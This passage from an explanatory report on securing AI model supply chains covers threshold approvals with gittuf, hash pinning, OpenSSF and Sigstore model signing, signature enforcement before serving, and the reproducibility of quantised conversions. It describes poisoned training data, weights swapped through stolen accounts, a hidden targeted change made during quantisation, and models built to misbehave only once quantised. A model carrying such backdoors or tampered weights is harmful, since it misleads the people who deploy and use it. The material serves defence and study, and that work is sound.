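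3. Priya pushes the commit and adds a signed entry to the log.
4. When the other maintainers next fetch the repository, gittuf checks that nobody has altered earlier entries and that two authorised people signed the change.

Tom's approval names the starting commit so that a thief cannot reuse it later to move the branch back to those weights. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains that the log records every move of a branch. The log develops the one that Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed. AIOrg can protect the rules in the same way, by requiring two owners to sign any change to them. An owner can use one key for ordinary work and another for changing the rules, so that the more powerful key is seldom on a computer connected to the internet.

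Suppose a thief takes Priya's signing key and write token and pushes harmful weights. Tom's copy of gittuf finds only one authorised signature and reports a violation. He can then mark the log entry as revoked and add a new commit that restores the last valid files. gittuf also revokes any later changes to the branch, including properly approved ones, because they were built on the harmful version. The maintainers have to reapply the approved changes.

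Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured how much storage and time gittuf adds, using copies of two large source-code repositories, Git and Kubernetes. Its records increased storage by 0.7 to 3.6 per cent. Checking only branch rules took less than a tenth of a second per push. With 30 additional rules for separate folders in Kubernetes, the check took 0.29 to 0.59 seconds per push, and checking 1,000 pushes took nearly seven minutes. A model repository would usually need fewer rules. Its large weights should not slow these checks, because Git stores only pointers to them.

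The evidence that gittuf stops attacks is less direct. The researchers, who also develop gittuf, examined seven past attacks and concluded that it could protect against all of them, but they reasoned from the design rather than re-enacting the attacks. Only the Top.gg and Gentoo attacks began with a stolen account. In the other five, the attackers got around the server's controls. The Top.gg case supports the researchers' argument for separating login from signing, since the attackers seem not to have had the contributor's SSH key. The commit they made on the website would have failed gittuf's check.

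On Hugging Face, gittuf would detect a harmful change but not prevent it. The hub does not check gittuf's rules, so it would accept the thief's push, and anyone who downloaded the model before Tom's next check would receive the harmful weights. gittuf's design document lists GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket as compatible hosts but not Hugging Face, so AIOrg would need to test whether the hub accepts the special references where gittuf keeps its records. Every maintainer would also have to use gittuf, because a push by someone who doesn't use it is not logged until a colleague adds an entry.

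### How much safer are two accounts than one?

Suppose an organisation has 20 members with the write role, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing their account to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. The 1 per cent is an assumption chosen for illustration. With *n* members and a yearly chance *p* for each, the probabilities are:

- At least one theft: 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.99^20 = 18.2 per cent.
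- Exactly one theft: *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 = 16.5 per cent.
- At least two thefts: 18.2 − 16.5 = 1.7 per cent.

If any one member can replace the weights, the chance of a theft that would let an attacker do so is nearly one in five each year. Requiring two members to approve the change reduces this to about one in 60, and requiring three reduces it to about one in 1,000. For a general threshold *k*, the probability is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) for every *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members from *n*.

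The 1.7 per cent includes years in which two unrelated thieves steal the accounts several months apart. An attacker needs both accounts at the same time, so the risk would be lower than that if thefts were independent and maintainers noticed them quickly.

But thefts are often connected. If two maintainers use the same laboratory computer, one infection could expose both accounts. Members who log in through their employer's identity provider all depend on that provider. A phishing campaign may send the whole team the same convincing email in one morning. The table adds to the separate risks a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody breaks into the identity provider and gains every member's account. The chance of at least two thefts among 20 members is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.017, or 3.7 per cent.

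| Members who can approve a change | Risks included | At least one account stolen | At least two accounts stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Separate thefts only | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 20 | Separate thefts and the shared event | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| 3 | Separate thefts only | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| 3 | Separate thefts and the shared event | 4.9% | 2.0% |

The shared event hardly changes the chance of losing one account among 20, but it more than doubles the chance of losing two. In the group of three, it makes losing two accounts almost 70 times as likely. Letting fewer people approve a release is therefore worthwhile, but most of the benefit disappears if they all depend on the same login provider.

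AIOrg can make it less likely that one break-in compromises several approvers by giving each approver a signing key on their own hardware device. Someone who broke into the identity provider could log in as Priya and Tom but could not produce their signatures. This works only if the provider's accounts cannot replace the keys on the approved list. Approvers can also lose their devices. With a threshold of two out of three, AIOrg could still publish if Lena lost hers, but not if Tom also lost his before Lena had replaced hers.

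### What can a second person check in a weight file?

A second approval is still useful even though a reviewer cannot read weights as they would read code, because Tom can answer two simpler questions, and the answers would expose many account thieves.

Tom can first ask Priya, by phone or in person, whether she meant to release anything. He can't rely on messages, because the thief may be reading hers and can easily write a convincing request in her name. He can then check whether the file is the one that AIOrg's training produced. If the training system recorded a SHA-256 hash when the run finished, Tom can compute the hash of the proposed file and compare the two. The hashes would differ if the thief had changed even one number in the weights.

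If Priya's account can edit the training system's records, the thief can replace the hash there too, and the comparison will show a match. AIOrg should therefore keep those records where no single maintainer can change them. Converting the weights to another format changes the hash even when every value stays the same, so the record has to include the hash after the last conversion. Otherwise, Tom will see a mismatch on every release and learn to ignore it.

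Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a fuller record. It would identify the training data, the code, the settings and the hash of the finished model, and a signature would tie these to that exact file. Tom could then check which run a file came from as well as whether it had changed. The position paper explains how to evaluate the proposal but reports no results yet. The researchers accept that integrity checks cannot rule out a hidden fault in a model's behaviour.

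Such a fault could enter before the final hash exists. If someone had poisoned the training data, the run would produce faulty weights, the system would record their hash correctly, and Priya would truthfully confirm that she wanted to publish them. Tom's phone call would also not help if Priya had poisoned the data herself. She would still need his approval, so she could not secretly substitute weights from an unrecorded run. She would have to leave her changes in the data or code, where a colleague might later find them.

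## What can a downloader check without trusting the hub?

A downloader can compare a model's files on their own computer with hashes they recorded earlier, which shows whether the files have changed. They can also check a signature there, which links the files to a signer. Either check can expose weights that an attacker uploaded from a stolen maintainer account. But the downloader first needs a trustworthy hash or the name of the right signer, and neither should come from a page the attacker can edit.

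### Pinning one version

With revision pinning, a program requests one commit by its hash instead of loading whatever the main branch points to. Someone who later steals the publisher's account can add commits and move the main branch, but can't change the weights in the pinned commit without changing its hash. A tag gives less protection, because anyone with write access can delete it and recreate it on a different commit.

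A program that requests a commit still relies on the hub to send that commit's files. The user can remove this dependence by recording the SHA-256 hash of every file and rejecting any download that does not match. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) calls this digest pinning. The table shows what a program would receive after different events.

| What happens | Program requests a commit | Program also checks recorded hashes |
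|---|---|---|
| A thief pushes new weights to the main branch | The chosen files | The chosen files |
| Somebody deletes the repository | An error | An error |
| An intruder replaces a file in the hub's storage | Possibly the intruder's file | An error |
| The chosen commit was already harmful | The harmful files | The harmful files |

The last row shows the main weakness of pinning. A developer who pinned a thief's commit would keep loading it even after AIOrg repaired the main branch. Pinning also keeps out other corrections until the developer pins a new commit.

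Developers can wait a few days before pinning a new version, so the maintainers have time to notice a theft. This works better against a malicious script than against poisoned weights, which might go unnoticed for months. A stronger check is to compare the weights with a hash that AIOrg has published on its own website.

Developers should also be careful where they copy a commit hash from. Hugging Face stores pull requests in the same repository as the model, so a hash in an online tutorial might point to a proposed change that no maintainer accepted.

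### Reused names and code from elsewhere

Pinning works well when a stranger takes over an abandoned account name, because the stranger cannot make different files that match the old commit hash. A pinned request fails unless the stranger has copied the original history, and then it returns the original files.

The developer has to pin every request to a commit hash, though. Many programs load the weights and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, with separate requests. If only the request for the weights is pinned, the program could load a tokenizer from the new owner.

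Code can also come from outside the pinned repository. For example, the configuration file of Translator_v1 might make the loading program fetch a script from a second repository. The pinned commit fixes the configuration file and therefore the script's address, but the owner of the second repository can still change the script. The developer needs to pin that repository too.

Pinning also doesn't control what a program downloads when it runs. The `loader.py` in the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter fetched a command from a text-sharing site each time it ran, so the attacker could have changed the command even if the downloader had pinned the file. Running the program without internet access would have blocked the download, and choosing a model that needs no code of its own would avoid the problem.

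### How a model signature works

To show who released the files, a publisher can sign the model itself. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. If AIOrg used it for Translator_v1, the process would be:

1. AIOrg's signing program computes a hash, such as SHA-256, of every file in the model's folder.
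2. It makes a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the whole list and saves the list and signature in one separate file, which AIOrg publishes with the model.
4. A downloader's program checks that the signature matches the list and comes from the expected signer.
5. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list.

*model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for a program that does this, confirms the order of the last two steps. Because one signature covers the whole list, an attacker cannot combine AIOrg's signed weights with a different tokenizer or configuration file.

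This strictness can be inconvenient. If the list includes the model card, correcting a spelling mistake in it makes the check fail until AIOrg signs again. Users can tell the program to ignore certain files, as IBM's *Signature verification* does for Git's own records. Ignoring a script would be dangerous, because an attacker could then change it without making the check fail.

Model signatures differ from commit signatures in what they cover and who can check them.

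| | Commit signature | Model signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer signs | The folder's hash, the previous commit, the named author and the message | A list of files and their hashes |
| How it covers the weights | Through a SHA-1 hash of the pointer file, which contains a SHA-256 hash | Directly, through a hash such as SHA-256 |
| Where a user can check it | In a Git copy of the repository | Wherever the files and signature file are |
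| Who can check it | Hugging Face, and anyone who has found the signer's public key elsewhere | Anyone who knows which key, certificate or identity to expect |
| What it shows about earlier versions | It fixes the history before the commit | Nothing |

A company that copies Translator_v1 to its own servers can therefore check a model signature there without Git or Hugging Face. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) distinguishes an integrity claim, in which a named party attests that a model has a particular hash, from a provenance claim about the process that produced it. A signed list of hashes supports only the integrity claim, so it gives the company little evidence of how AIOrg made the model.

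Like a commit signature, a model signature stays valid if an attacker moves users back to an older version. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage could also substitute a different model signed by the same party. To prevent both attacks, the user has to specify the model and version they expect as well as the signer. Pinning the hashes of a particular release has the same effect.

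### Long-held keys and keyless signing

OMS lets publishers choose how to sign. AIOrg could create a private key, keep it for years, and publish the matching public key or a certificate for it. This is simple for downloaders, who can save the public key once and use it to check every later release.

Signing with a key is harder for the publisher than for the downloader. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lists the difficulties as proving who owns a key, keeping it safe, and convincing users to accept a new one after a theft. Google (2025) argues that the average developer does not want to manage keys or replace stolen ones.

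Sigstore's alternative is keyless signing. It does use a key, but only briefly, and the signer does not have to keep it. Sigstore describes the steps, which would work as follows for Priya:

1. Priya logs in through a provider such as Google. The provider gives her signing program a token that confirms her email address.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the key to Priya's address and enters the certificate in a public log.
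4. The program signs the list of hashes with the private key.
5. It sends the signature to Rekor, a second public log, which adds the time and publishes the entry.

The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Users can still check the signature years later, because AIOrg publishes the certificate with the model, along with proof that the signature is in the log. The time recorded in the log shows that Priya signed before the certificate expired. A build service can sign the same way, using its own identity instead of a person's.

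With keyless signing, users have to trust the login provider and Fulcio instead of Hugging Face. PyPI's *Security model* compares this to the way browsers trust certificate authorities to link a website's address to its key. Fulcio could issue a certificate in Priya's name to the wrong person, by mistake or after a break-in. The public log makes such a certificate visible, and Sigstore's *Security model* requires users' programs to reject any certificate that is not in the log.

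Keyless signing also permanently publishes the signer's email address. An organisation can use a shared address instead, as IBM does, or run its own private version of Sigstore.

### What happens when somebody steals the login

Fulcio accepts a valid token from a login provider as enough proof of identity. A thief who takes over Priya's Google account can therefore sign harmful weights in her name, and a downloader who expects her signature will see nothing wrong. A thief who has only her Hugging Face session cannot do this, as long as she signs with a separate login that the session does not help the thief access.

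Theft is still easier to detect with keyless signing than with a long-held key. A thief who copies Priya's long-held key can sign files in private and send them to a single victim, so she might never find out. But a thief who uses her Google account has to create entries in the public logs, because users' programs would otherwise reject the certificate.

Somebody has to look for those entries, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises signers to monitor the use of their identities and to protect their logins with two-factor authentication. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on rekor-monitor, a program that notifies owners of new signatures under their identities. If AIOrg releases two models a year, an unexpected entry would be easy to recognise. A company whose build service signs hundreds of files a day would need software to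 compare the log with its own records.

A company can use the log to notice that a rogue insider has released a model as if the company had signed it, but the log does not block the release. *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore overstates the protection when it suggests that the log stops such releases. Anyone who downloads the model before the company responds can still receive a harmful file with a valid signature. Threshold signing could prevent the release, since the insider would need a colleague's signature too.

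Recovery is also awkward. Nobody can remove entries from Rekor, even illegitimate ones, according to the abstract of a talk at KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe (2025), a software conference. Revoking the certificate would achieve little, because it expired soon after the thief used it. AIOrg would have to tell users to reject particular hashes, or every signature that Rekor recorded between the theft and the recovery. Rekor, not the signer, sets the times in the log, so they are better evidence than the dates in Git commits.

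### Publishers that sign their models

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a hub that signs models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. A "Signed" badge marks these models on the website. But another NVIDIA document describes complete coverage of the catalogue as an eventual goal. Nobody appears to have published an independent count, so checking each model is safer than assuming NVIDIA has signed it.

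NVIDIA signs models with a long-held key and tells users to download the matching certificate from NGC's own web address. Checking a signature against this certificate can detect a damaged file or an altered copy on another site. But an intruder who controlled NGC's servers could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and a new user's check would still succeed. Someone who had saved the certificate earlier, or confirmed it by another route, would notice the change.

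The check is also not automatic. NVIDIA packages many models as NIM containers, which are ready-made software for running them. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NIM automatically compares the files it downloads with checksums (short values such as hashes), but the user has to check the signature separately. To do this, the user finds which version of the model the container uses, downloads that version and its signature, fetches the certificate and runs the verification program. The user does this on a fresh copy of the model in a separate folder, so they still rely on NIM's checksums for the copy that the container runs.

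Publishers can also sign models that they host elsewhere. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, according to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. It uses keyless signing and publishes the email address that users should expect on its own website, where an attacker who took over its Hugging Face account could not change it.

### Checking before a model runs

A signature protects a service only if a program refuses to run files that fail the check. In July 2026, Kliukovkin examined signature enforcement in KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. When a service starts, a KServe component called the storage initializer often downloads the model from a hub or a storage service, but it does not check the files it receives. Kliukovkin found that some publishers now sign their models, but signature checks on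 these downloads still had to be enforced manually.

Companies that use Kubernetes often check the software they run automatically before a service starts, when the checking program has the model's address but not its files. One existing tool can check OMS signatures after the download, but only for services that an operator has labelled, and it cannot compare a model with a pinned hash.

Kliukovkin proposed adding both checks to the storage initializer. The initializer would stop the service from starting if a hash was wrong, the signature was missing or the checking program crashed. A missing signature must count as a failure because an attacker who controls the storage can delete it. The proposal also includes a mode that only warns the operator, which Kliukovkin describes as a temporary step with no security value. KServe had not adopted the design when the study appeared.

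The study also measured how much time hashing would add, using files of 14 GB and 140 GB. A model with 70 billion weights is about 140 GB.

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Hash each part as it arrives | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Download everything, then hash it | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

The time hashing takes is a poor reason to skip the check. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the time taken, because the processor could hash the data faster than the disk could store it. Hashing afterwards added 53 per cent for the larger file, because the computer had to read all 140 GB back from the disk. These results come from one server with a fairly slow disk, and hashing during the download might add more time on faster equipment. The test also did not include checking the signature,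 though the time for that does not depend on the size of the model.

A check at download cannot detect later changes to the files. In Kliukovkin's design, another program with access to the same storage could alter them after the check, and restarting only the main program would not trigger a new check. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) addresses this by checking the weights each time they reach the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model.

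An ordinary hash processes a file from beginning to end, which is slow on a GPU because GPUs are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them in parallel. One of its methods then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single hash remains, which changes if any block changes.

Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry, using the newer hash function SHA-3 on a GPU, was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. With SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions to speed up, the gain was at most 30 times on the same GPU and about 52 times on a data-centre GPU. The largest model they tested had 1.6 billion weights and took up 8.6 GB, far smaller than many current models. A publisher would also have to sign Sentry's type of hash, which differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of a file.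 Sentry's model check covers only the weights, so a user would need another check for scripts and configuration files.

A company must also decide what to do with unsigned models. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate, still untested, that can allow a model, block it, or, if evidence about its signer or origin is missing, quarantine it for human review. On an open hub where few publishers sign, the gate could quarantine nearly everything, so a company might do better to apply it first to the few models its important services use.

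### Why a signature does not cover a converted model

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantised version, which is much smaller because it stores each weight less precisely, for example in about 4 bits instead of 16. The person who converts the model is often not the original publisher. The converted files contain different bytes from the originals, so their hashes do not appear in the publisher's signed list, even if the conversion was honest.

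The converter could sign the new file, but that signature would show only who produced it. A dishonest converter could add a hidden fault and still sign the result. To check that the file came from the signed original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders could repeat the conversion of a model to GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and similar programs use. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories with GGUF models. Two contained no suitable weight file. None of the other 198 recorded all the inputs needed to repeat the conversion, although 19 model cards named the version of llama.cpp.

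The result of 0 out of 198 measures documentation, so some of the files may still be reproducible. The original weights and any calibration data were apparently available for 148 of the repositories. The missing information is how the conversion program was built, and GGUF has no standard field for it.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they succeeded with one. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven on a computer with an Intel-type processor and five on one with an ARM processor:

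- **The recipe.** A label such as "Q4_K_M" does not fully determine how precisely to store each part of the model. The researchers read the actual choices from the converted file.
- **A compiler setting.** Some builds of llama.cpp combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once, while others round twice. These tiny differences can change the stored weights.

Calibration data caused another problem. Converters often run a model on sample text to find which weights matter most, then use the results to guide the conversion. When the researchers repeated this step on one model with the same text, none of the 186 sets of results matched exactly. Using the new results changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A converter therefore has to publish the calibration results themselves.

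If untampered conversions of a model can differ, an attacker can hide changes among those differences. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the researchers estimated that about two million small, evenly spread alterations could pass as ordinary differences between computers. They also made a targeted change that led the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Their statistical tests missed this change, but an exact comparison would have caught both it and the evenly spread alterations.

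Liu and Tsai recommend that converters use the compiler setting that gave matching results across the computers they tested. They tested its effect on quality once and found no measurable change. Converters would then sign a list of all their inputs, and independent volunteers would repeat the conversion and record the results in a public log. Most users could rely on those results instead of repeating the conversion themselves.

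Even an honest conversion would reproduce a fault in the original model, and researchers have built models that behave normally until somebody quantises them. Users with enough memory and disk space can check the publisher's signature and convert the model themselves, which avoids relying on an unknown converter. They would still have to trust the original weights and the conversion program.

### Which signer should the user expect?

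The verification program can confirm that a particular person or company signed a file, but not whether they were the right signer. For a keyless signature, the user has to supply the expected identity and the login provider. An impostor can sign a fake copy of Translator_v1 with their own email address and put that address in the model card. The check will then succeed for a user who copies the address from the card.

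The right signer may not be the company that trained the model. NVIDIA's announcement shows its "Signed" badge on a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. The certificate confirms that NVIDIA published those files but is not a statement from Meta, so the user has to decide whether to trust NVIDIA to have obtained and packaged the right weights. For a quantised file, the expected signer might be a hobbyist whom the user knows only by an account name.

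A publisher's own website is usually the best place to find the expected signer, if the user already knows the correct address. Earlier releases can help too. If the same identity has signed every version of Translator_v1 for two years, a new signer is a reason to contact AIOrg before using the files. But a first release has no such record, and publishers sometimes change signers for ordinary reasons.

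A company can decide this once for each model and store the answer in a list that its download program checks. It should record where each identity came from and require a second person to approve changes, because an attacker who can edit the list can make their own signature the expected one. It should also review the list occasionally, because if AIOrg's domain expires, a stranger could buy it, recreate Priya's email address, and might be able to obtain new certificates in her name.
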